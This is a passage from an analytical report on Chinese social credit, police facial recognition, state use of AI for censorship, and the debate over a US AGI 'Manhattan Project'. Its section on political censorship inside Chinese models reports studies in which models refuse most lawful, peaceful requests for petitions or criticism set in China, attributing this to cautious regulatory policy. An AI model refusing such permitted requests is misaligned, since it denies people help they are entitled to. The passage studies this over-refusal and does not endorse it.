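On 4 October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". The China Project's *Social credit system* (2018) noted that he named it alongside censorship, religious persecution and the mass detentions in Xinjiang. Horsley replied in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that the system did not exist as people generally portrayed it. The detentions were real and well documented, so naming them alongside a system that did not exist as described gave Beijing something easy to refute.

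Such corrections had been available for more than two years when the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal included a ban on general-purpose social scoring by public authorities. Brussee wrote in *China's digital paradox* that the Commission appeared to have taken inspiration from Western depictions of China. This is his inference about the drafters' motives, but the practice they proposed to ban clearly resembles those depictions.

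The ban in the final Act has applied since February 2025 and covers companies as well as governments. It prohibits AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to disproportionate bad treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of their lives. Texas has since banned its government agencies from using AI for social scoring.

China's court blacklist would probably be legal under the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring. It does penalise people in an unrelated part of life, by keeping them off planes over unpaid debts. But the Act covers only AI, and the blacklist relies on a judge to make the decision and a database to enforce it. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which might exempt much of the Xinjiang platform too. Supporters can defend the ban without the Chinese example, because it could,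 for example, stop a European welfare office from using a model to pick out suspected fraudsters from unrelated details of their private lives.

### Penalties and appeals

A blacklist can do serious harm even when no one is given a score. Liu Hu, a Chinese journalist who wrote about corruption, lost a defamation case and found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him for failing to comply with the judgment. This is how the regulations were meant to work. If a court punishes someone for criticising an official, blacklisting adds to the punishment.

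Appeal rights are weak where the penalties are harshest. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules, people who think a court has listed them wrongly must first ask that same court to correct the entry. If it refuses, they have ten days to ask the next higher court to review the decision, and the listing stays in force in the meantime. Companies on the market regulator's list have stronger formal protections, with advance notice, a chance to object and the right to sue, though the courts that would hear their case are also part of the state.

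The Supreme People's Court has acknowledged that improper enforcement is fairly serious in some regions, according to Huanqiu's report. In July 2025 the court published model cases on how to distinguish dishonest debtors from those who cannot pay (Backer 2025, *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering*). This suggests that lower courts had not always made the distinction. MERICS warns of an "acute risk" that officials will use "credit" as an arbitrary label to justify disproportionate punishments.

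*China just announced a new social credit law. Here's what it means*, an article from around the time of the 2022 draft law that Pearls and Irritations reposted, found no evidence that the state had abused social credit for widespread social control, but said the state could still use the system to restrict individual rights. That seems a fair reading of the evidence on social credit, though not of Chinese surveillance as a whole. Daum objects to using social credit as shorthand for all Chinese surveillance, and Brussee considers other practices more invasive. The closest documented match to the imaginary citizen score is in Xinjiang, where police ran a scoring system outside the social credit system and deducted points for having a beard or being Uyghur.

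## Facial recognition and language models in policing and censorship

The social credit system makes little use of AI, but Chinese police buy a great deal of facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues conclude in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, that these purchases reduce later unrest, and that the companies selling it go on to develop more software. Their evidence that unrest leads to purchases is better than their evidence that purchases reduce unrest.

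### From unrest to police purchases

The study covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. The researchers also searched almost three million government contracts for those won by 7,837 companies that work on facial recognition, and found 28,023 with police and other security bodies. The companies include the camera maker Hikvision, so some of these contracts may be for equipment that contains little AI.

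When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases rose by about 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations) in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else could still have caused both. A new industrial zone, for example, might bring labour disputes and also tax revenue for police equipment. The researchers needed a cause of unrest that was unrelated to police budgets, so they used the weather. A thunderstorm, for example, can keep protesters at home. They used an algorithm to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted local unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it helped predict where unrest would occur on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China.

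The researchers then found that police bought more facial recognition after the unrest that the weather predicted, by 0.38 standard deviations in the main result. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median over 100 different splits was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which suggests that police were not just replacing cameras damaged by storms.

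### Did the purchases prevent protest?

To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked at how much unrest prefectures had when the weather favoured it. The effect of such weather was a quarter smaller in prefectures where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition. For example, weather that would otherwise lead to eight extra unrest events would lead to six. The effect was more than halved where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

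In the basic version of the calculation, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The researchers also acknowledge that, unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition each police force already owned was not random. A force that bought a lot of it may also have recruited more informants or settled more grievances.

The researchers found no clear effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result is not simply due to well-run local governments buying more technology. But the two estimates are so imprecise that the real difference between them could be small. The study also measures unrest that reached the news, so a fall could mean that people were less angry or more afraid, or that journalists reported less.

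### What the companies gained

A company that won its first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of them were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call such contracts "politically motivated", but they infer the motive from the timing.

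The researchers compared these companies with others that had won contracts from non-police agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers released about ten more products than the others. After adjusting for company size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically clear. The researchers consider this adjustment too strict, because money is one way a contract helps a company. But if money explains most of the effect, a large contract from a hospital might have done nearly as much for innovation as one from the police.

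### Pei's case for informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on organised people. He drew much of his evidence from local government yearbooks. He estimates in *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024) that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million informants of the most common type, most of them unpaid. Two police and Party watchlists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, so there may be more informants than people on the lists. At politically sensitive times, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target.

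This network lets the state manage with a small secret police. Pei told The Diplomat (2024) that the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. If it had as many agents per person as East Germany's Stasi, it would have 8.4 million.

Pei also thinks the technology is easy to defeat. In Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, he says a mask or hat can make it hard for cameras to recognise someone, and foil around a phone stops the police from tracking it. It is much harder to know which colleague is an informant. Early police technology was also less capable than it looked. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), which cites New York Times reporting, officers' smart glasses worked only if a person stood still for several seconds, and the billboards that shamed jaywalkers relied on people sorting through photographs. Both may well have improved since.

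The informants are limited too, since only about 3 per cent of reports from the common type concern dissidents and other political enemies. Pei says the system can monitor known threats but cannot predict new ones, and the protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 surprised the government. He accepts that technology gives Chinese police powers the Stasi lacked. If someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, for example, the Shanghai police can locate them as soon as they turn on their phone.

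The two accounts are compatible. Informants and officials could prevent most protests while facial recognition prevented some of the rest, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Pei can estimate the number of informants because yearbooks report figures on them, but he acknowledges that the technical details are secret, so his evidence is much better on what people do than on how much the software adds.

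A good test of Pei's argument would be to add the number of informants in each prefecture to the weather study. If the effect of facial recognition then disappeared, that would support him. If the effect was just as strong where informants were scarce, technology would look more important than he allows. Budget cuts might provide another test, because local governments pay about 85 per cent of domestic security costs and cameras need constant cleaning and repair. If unrest rose where cameras had failed but informants had stayed, that would count against Pei.

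Police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This counts slightly against his view, because software seems to have replaced some patrols, but it does not show that software can replace neighbours who inform.

### Language models in censorship and the courts

Most of this evidence predates the spread of language models, which can read and summarise text as well as match faces. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined how the Chinese state uses these newer systems by testing models and reading procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study. The researchers chose the areas they considered most revealing, so their findings do not show how common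 these uses are.

The study found that AI now does much of online censorship, scanning posts, flagging possible violations and deleting banned material within seconds. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their own services, which has created a market for these tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell theirs to smaller companies. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements. This fits poorly with the study's opening claim that AI is turning state control into "a precision instrument".

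Beijing is encouraging courts to use AI to draft paperwork and recommend judgments and sentences. iFlytek, whose former subsidiary sells to the PLA, is a major supplier. Judges can ignore the recommendations, so the effect on defendants depends on how often they do. Ryan and colleagues warn that such tools could deepen discrimination and make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

The state is also developing models to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and is already testing some of them. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the market for products in them is small. The state's monitoring projects are at an earlier stage than the censorship tools, but reports on AI repression often group together systems at very different stages of development.

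| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Warnings about the travel of "high-risk" Uyghurs | A ChatGPT user's request for help with a proposal |
| In development or testing | Monitoring of minority languages | ASPI's research |
| Purchased | Facial recognition for local police | Government contracts |
| In use | Automated deletion of banned posts | ASPI's research on censorship tools |

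### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes the proposal about Uyghurs. A user who was probably connected to a government body wanted help writing it, for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records. Another user asked for project plans and publicity for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either system. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (June 2026) reported that more banned accounts, probably from China, had sought help designing social media monitoring.

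OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides better evidence of a working operation. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, along with traces of older operations the user had described, including a fake death notice for a living dissident.

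The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and trials of DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition model on local computers. OpenAI could not verify the claim about the models. If it is true, the police, like the PLA, were running free models without needing the developers' help.

The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody, and some of its videos had fewer than ten views. In another update, the user said the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments. But harassment can hurt a dissident whose family the police can reach, even if few other people see it.

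OpenAI sees only what people type into its own products. Officials in China need a VPN to use ChatGPT, and a careful agency would keep secret work off an American company's servers. OpenAI also uses these reports to promote what it calls "democratic AI", so it has an interest in publicising such cases. Its evidence for the Takaichi campaign is convincing because other people can look up the posts.

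### Political censorship inside Chinese models

Chinese language models also censor their own answers. The clearest test is in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a criticism of a policy or organising a petition. Each request came in versions that were identical except for the cities and government named. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, and another Washington and Atlanta. The table gives the percentage of requests that four Chinese models refused, with 72 requests in each column.

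| Model | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8 | 12.5 |

General caution cannot explain these differences, because only the place changed. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the campaign was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could mobilise people. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused some requests only to criticise the government.

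Liu and colleagues have weaker evidence that Chinese models refuse more political requests in general. They tested four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

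*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared Chinese and non-Chinese models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so weaker general ability does not fully explain it. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and many of the models they tested are now obsolete.

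Most users will rarely notice this censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on a wide range of social topics and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of requests in English, compared with 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5. The models differed in the subjects they refused, which for DeepSeek included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

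Counting refusals also misses fluent answers that give only the official line, which are harder for readers to recognise as censorship than refusals are. *DeepSeek for healthcare* quotes DeepSeek's answer to a question about whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties. The answer included the claims that the policy was "scientifically based and timely" and its measures were "necessary and justified". CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models.

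### Where the censorship comes from

A company can censor a model in two ways. It can block questions or answers with a filter on its own servers, whatever the model would have written. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) shows DeepSeek's service returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The company can also train the model to avoid a subject or take the official position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six Chinese models failed a test on Taiwan's status, and that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the "One China principle". A downloaded copy of a model runs without the server's filter but keeps whatever the company trained into it.

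Chinese rules require companies to control both the training data and the answers of their AI models. Public AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the national image. Providers have to pass a government security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard that sets numerical thresholds for these duties. A company must reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal or undesirable". It must check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must pass. It must also test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

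These rules give companies a strong reason to censor too much, because a forbidden answer can get them into trouble with the regulator, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user. Liu and colleagues found that models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify requests, so the excessive refusals probably reflect a cautious policy rather than an inability to tell the two apart.

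Regulation is the most plausible explanation, because Chinese models avoid much the same subjects that the rules require companies to control. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Pan and Xu claim to have proved that regulation is the cause, since Chinese models also differ from American ones in training data and design. Comparing versions of one model from before and after a rule took effect would be a stronger test.

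American models have this problem too. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten models identical political requests about ten countries. Although the testers were in Australia, American models sometimes behaved as if the speech laws of countries such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia applied there.

### Exports of surveillance technology

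China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Some governments have clearly used it against opponents. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a Quartz article on how Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent after protests. But the government had repressed its opponents long before it had the cameras, so the case does not show how much difference the cameras made.

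A 2023 paper on the trade in surveillance AI, by the same four economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy the technology from China, and more so in years of unrest. Their political institutions also tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchases. The technology may have made these governments more repressive, or governments already planning a crackdown may have bought it in preparation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare buyers with similar governments that wanted the technology but could not get it.

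Pei expects buyers to gain some surveillance capacity but much less control than Beijing has. A foreign government can import the cameras, he told China Leadership Monitor, but it lacks the Chinese Communist Party's reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods, which supplies the informants. He bases this judgement on his research in China and has not measured what happened in the buying countries.

### Police use in democracies

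Police in democracies use facial recognition too. British forces scan crowds for people on watchlists, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a Home Office announcement about using the technology to catch "high-harm offenders". American police have arrested innocent people after false matches. One of those arrested, Robert Williams, sued Detroit, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match.

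Legal limits on facial recognition vary widely. The EU's AI Act bans police from using it live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires prior approval from a court or independent authority. The United States has no comparable national law, but some cities have set their own limits. Portland banned the technology in public places, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*.

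Ryan and colleagues argue that the crucial difference between China and democracies is intent, because the Chinese state designs the harm, while harm in democracies usually results from neglect. That fairly describes the Xinjiang platform, but it fits a camera that finds a missing child in Shanghai less well. Intent is also harder to establish than whether people can challenge the police. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes a Chinese city's facial recognition system for which data safeguards varied between agencies and civil society groups had few ways to examine or contest its use. In Britain, Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over its live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

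## The 2024 proposal for an American AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to fund a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The commission put this first among the ten recommendations it considered most important, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report, according to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The case for the programme depends on China racing towards the same goal and on the winner gaining a lasting advantage.

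### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most researchers would call systems that meet the second condition superintelligence, so the commission was asking for more than "AGI" usually implies.

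The proposal in USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) has two steps. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and an unspecified amount of money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before anyone else's.

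Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Money was probably not the main obstacle. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to $740 billion for the year. A government programme could still have changed who got scarce chips and electricity, and who controlled the result.

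### The evidence that China was racing

Most of the commission's evidence concerned Chinese technology policy in general. The chapter describes the state programmes behind China's first atomic bomb, in 1964, and a supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. These show that Beijing can run a crash programme, but not that it was running one for AGI. The commission's key findings on AI cover chips, computing power, models and data, and mention no Chinese AGI project. The closest is a finding that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models". Companies also build advanced models to sell products such as chatbots, so these efforts were not necessarily aimed at AGI. In the same findings, the commission judged the United States to be ahead in chips, total computing power and models, and described China's success as "mixed".

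Commissioners were more definite in interviews. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed".

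The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers AI, called the evidence "threadbare" on the day the report came out. That is a fair description of the published findings. The commission also received classified briefings, so its members may have known more, but readers could not check this.

The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because a mistaken belief about a rival helped sustain it. American leaders started it partly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The German army gave up on building one in 1942, but the Allies did not find out how little progress the Germans had made until late 1944.

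### What the commission has said since

The commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body to bring together the government's tools of economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. That November, the Trump administration set up the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI, a different goal from that of the 2024 proposal. The president's order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

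In March 2026 the commission published a staff paper that is hard to reconcile with the 2024 proposal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes China as organised around open models and rapid deployment, and says Beijing expects leadership in AI to come from "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity. A staff analyst does not speak for the commissioners, but the commission's own expert had evidently not concluded that China was racing all-out to AGI.

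Kuiken was vice-chair by the time the commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. One chapter covers what it calls China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia reports that the commission now wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The recommendations Radio Free Asia describes do not include an AGI programme. The commission's emphasis has moved to controlling who supplies and uses AI, but it has not necessarily withdrawn the earlier proposal.

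### The case that China mainly wants adoption

The best official evidence is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for more than 70 per cent of the country to be using new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not define these percentages, so an official could perhaps meet the target by counting every phone with an AI assistant. The targets are good evidence of what Beijing considers important, but a poor measure of whether it succeeds. The plan sets no target for AGI, though it goes beyond adoption and calls for research into basic theory and new model architectures.

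China's spending also suggests that Beijing may not believe AGI will decide the century, since one might expect it to spend more if it did. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate for China went up to $98 billion, so the American companies spent about four to nine times as much. By Luong's figures, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. But these figures depend on what Chinese companies could buy as well as what they wanted to buy, and the infrastructure totals do not separate training new models from running existing ones.

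Graylin's Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals, with the United States racing towards AGI while Chinese companies deploy "good enough" AI at enormous scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, and attributes this to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy.

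Some of the evidence for Chinese adoption is weaker than it looks. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, point out that China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and 18 fully automated port terminals. Factories had robots long before language models, so these figures are evidence that China automates quickly, but not that it has chosen adoption over AGI. They also describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as treating thousands of patients a day, but in the original Tsinghua study both the doctors and the patients were software. Their report that 260 hospitals have DeepSeek's models is more relevant, though a hospital can install a model without relying on it.

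### The case that China also wants AGI

The heads of Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and might take two, five or ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first objective, and in September he described it as a step toward superintelligence.

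Such statements are decent evidence of what the companies want, but some are stronger evidence than others. Liang had a hedge fund's money and no outside investors to impress, whereas Wu sells cloud computing, and the promise of AGI helps him justify large investments to shareholders. Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years supports its statements, but it could rent the same data centres to ordinary businesses.

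Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a different kind of evidence, because building it took substantial effort and scarce chips. It came close enough to the American frontier to show that Moonshot wanted more than last year's technology. But its main strength was coding, which Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) calls sophisticated, and that strength would be useful both for selling coding agents and for automating AI research.

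None of this shows what the Chinese state wants. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. Translators render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". Luong, citing earlier CSET research, explains that in Chinese documents it refers to broadly capable systems, which need not match human intelligence. An analyst who searches English translations for "AGI" may therefore find an ambition that isn't in the original. However, a government that funds increasingly broad systems may still develop AGI, whether or not it has a specific term for it.

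At least one state-backed laboratory is more clearly pursuing AGI. The city of Beijing supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, has spent years on AI that reasons more like a person. In March 2023 Zhu urged the government to give AGI the same importance as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. This was close to proposing a Chinese Manhattan Project, 20 months before the American proposal. But Zhu's institute stood to benefit, and the Chinese government is not known to have adopted the idea, so his speech, like the commission's report in the United States, does not prove what government policy is.

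More general state support is hard to interpret. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and that Beijing subsidises customers' access to existing models. Cheap electricity helps both a laboratory training a frontier model and a hospital running a small one. In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin thinks the practice emerged from commercial competition, as Alibaba tried to attract cloud customers and DeepSeek researchers. Both could be right if the companies started releasing the models for their own reasons and the state later saw the benefit.

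There are signs that Beijing now values the models themselves. According to Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, it was considering controls in July on model weights, training data and chip designs. It would have little reason to guard the weights if it regarded them as ordinary goods. Its approach to buying chips looks less urgent. Beijing has required companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed the sales, and Graylin cites Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remarks that none had been sold. If Beijing thought a few months would decide the contest, it would presumably have let companies buy the chips.

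Beijing also has not pooled its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, as one would expect in a crash programme. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls competition among Chinese AI companies brutal, and Graylin says they compete with one another far more than they coordinate. There is good evidence that several Chinese companies want AGI and that the state wants strong models, but little public evidence of a state programme racing to AGI.

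### Adoption by necessity

Because China is short of chips, its present behaviour is a poor guide to what it wants. A country with a limited supply cannot match the largest American training runs, but it can use a smaller model in thousands of factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deployment largely to constraints created by American export controls. Liang described a similar constraint at DeepSeek, telling 36Kr that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

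China's AI Plus plan puts adoption first, but this would be much better evidence that Beijing doesn't want AGI if China could buy all the chips it wanted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is initially a 50 per cent chance that Beijing wants AGI. If chips are scarce, a government that wants AGI might still put adoption first 80 per cent of the time, because it has few alternatives, and one that doesn't want AGI might do so 90 per cent of the time. Seeing China put adoption first should then lower the estimate that it wants AGI only from 50 to 47 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.7). If chips were plentiful, a government that wanted AGI might put adoption first only 20 per cent of the time. With the 90 per cent figure unchanged, the same observation would lower the estimate to 18 per cent (0.2 ÷ 1.1).

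Adoption might also be a means to AGI. Luong describes a loop in which cheap models spread through factories and robots, and companies use the resulting data to improve the models. If future progress depends on data from the physical world, China could be working towards AGI through what looks like ordinary industrial policy. This remains a hypothesis, since data from a welding robot may improve other welding robots without making a model better at science.

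China's use of its growing chip supply should be more informative. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, relays reports of a plan to invest $532 billion in computing over five years and of a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips. If DeepSeek used most of those chips for a single training run, that would be evidence of a push for the frontier, whereas renting them out to run existing models would support the adoption account.

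### Would the first to reach AGI keep its lead?

Even if China is racing, finishing second might not matter much. The best argument that it would is about AI that does AI research. Developers already use models to write code and help build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this as a spectrum. At the far end, models would build their successors without human help. They cannot do this yet but may be close.

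Suppose an American laboratory reaches that point six months before a Chinese one, and that research then goes ten times as fast. In those six months, the American laboratory makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the Chinese laboratory then speeds up by the same factor, it stays six months behind, but that lag now represents five years of progress at the old pace. A large advantage in computing power could widen the gap further, because automated researchers need chips to run and to test their ideas. Rhodium Group expects the American computing advantage over China to peak at about seven times in 2027 if Washington takes a permissive approach to controls.

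The leader would have those six months to turn its technical lead into a lasting one. It might, for example, find holes in the other side's military networks or design much better missile defences. Anthropic and many advocates of tough China policy want tighter chip controls partly because they think this period is near. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, regarded self-improvement as another step in normal development. Anthropic sells frontier models and Nvidia sells chips, so both have a commercial interest in the positions they take.

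The tenfold speed-up is the weakest part of the example, because automated researchers could have ideas much faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish. If research only doubled in speed, a six-month lead would equal one year of progress at the old pace, which is large but much less likely to be decisive.

Graylin doubts that the AI race has a finish line. He argues that competitors copy quickly, and that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two or three months, shorter than CAISI's recent estimates of six to eight months. The nuclear example supports his argument more strongly than he suggests, because the United States could not turn even four years of monopoly into permanent dominance. But the comparison may fail because AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might be able to design its successor.

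He also compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, alone while China collects hares. The comparison assumes what he needs to prove, because a lone hunter can never catch the stag, but a country might develop AGI alone. His argument for cooperation is stronger on safety, since an accident in either country could harm the other.

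Political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case that adoption matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, make a country powerful when they spread through its whole economy. That spread takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mass production more widely and became the stronger economy. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

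If AI follows this pattern, reaching AGI a few months early would matter little, and a Manhattan Project would pursue the wrong goal. That would not mean China is winning. Ding argued in a 2023 article that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. This conflicts with Klaassen and McDonald's view that China may be years ahead in deployment.

Ding's historical cases may not apply to AGI as the commission defined it. Factories adopted electricity slowly because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new skills. A system that surpassed people at every task could do much of the redesign and training itself, though laws, unions, construction times and cautious managers would still slow its adoption. Armies are also slow to adopt technology. According to Graylin, security accreditation for the Pentagon's more sensitive networks can take over 12 months, longer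 than most estimates of the American lead. A government that believed it had a brief, decisive advantage could waive accreditation, at the risk of relying on a system nobody had properly tested.

A lead also lasts only as long as the model stays secret. An open-weight release gives the model away at once, and Graylin notes reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Theft would help China less if research had sped up tenfold, because a stolen copy would go out of date within weeks and China would need enough chips to run it at scale. The copy could still let China start its own automated research. During the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy.

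## Chip export controls and the copying of model outputs

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead in AI by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Supporters of these export controls argue that China has the engineers and electricity to match American companies and mainly lacks computing power. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, argues that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei and that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both sides say their policy is the way to win the race. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended chip sales in July 2025 by saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

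### Four years of rules and reversals

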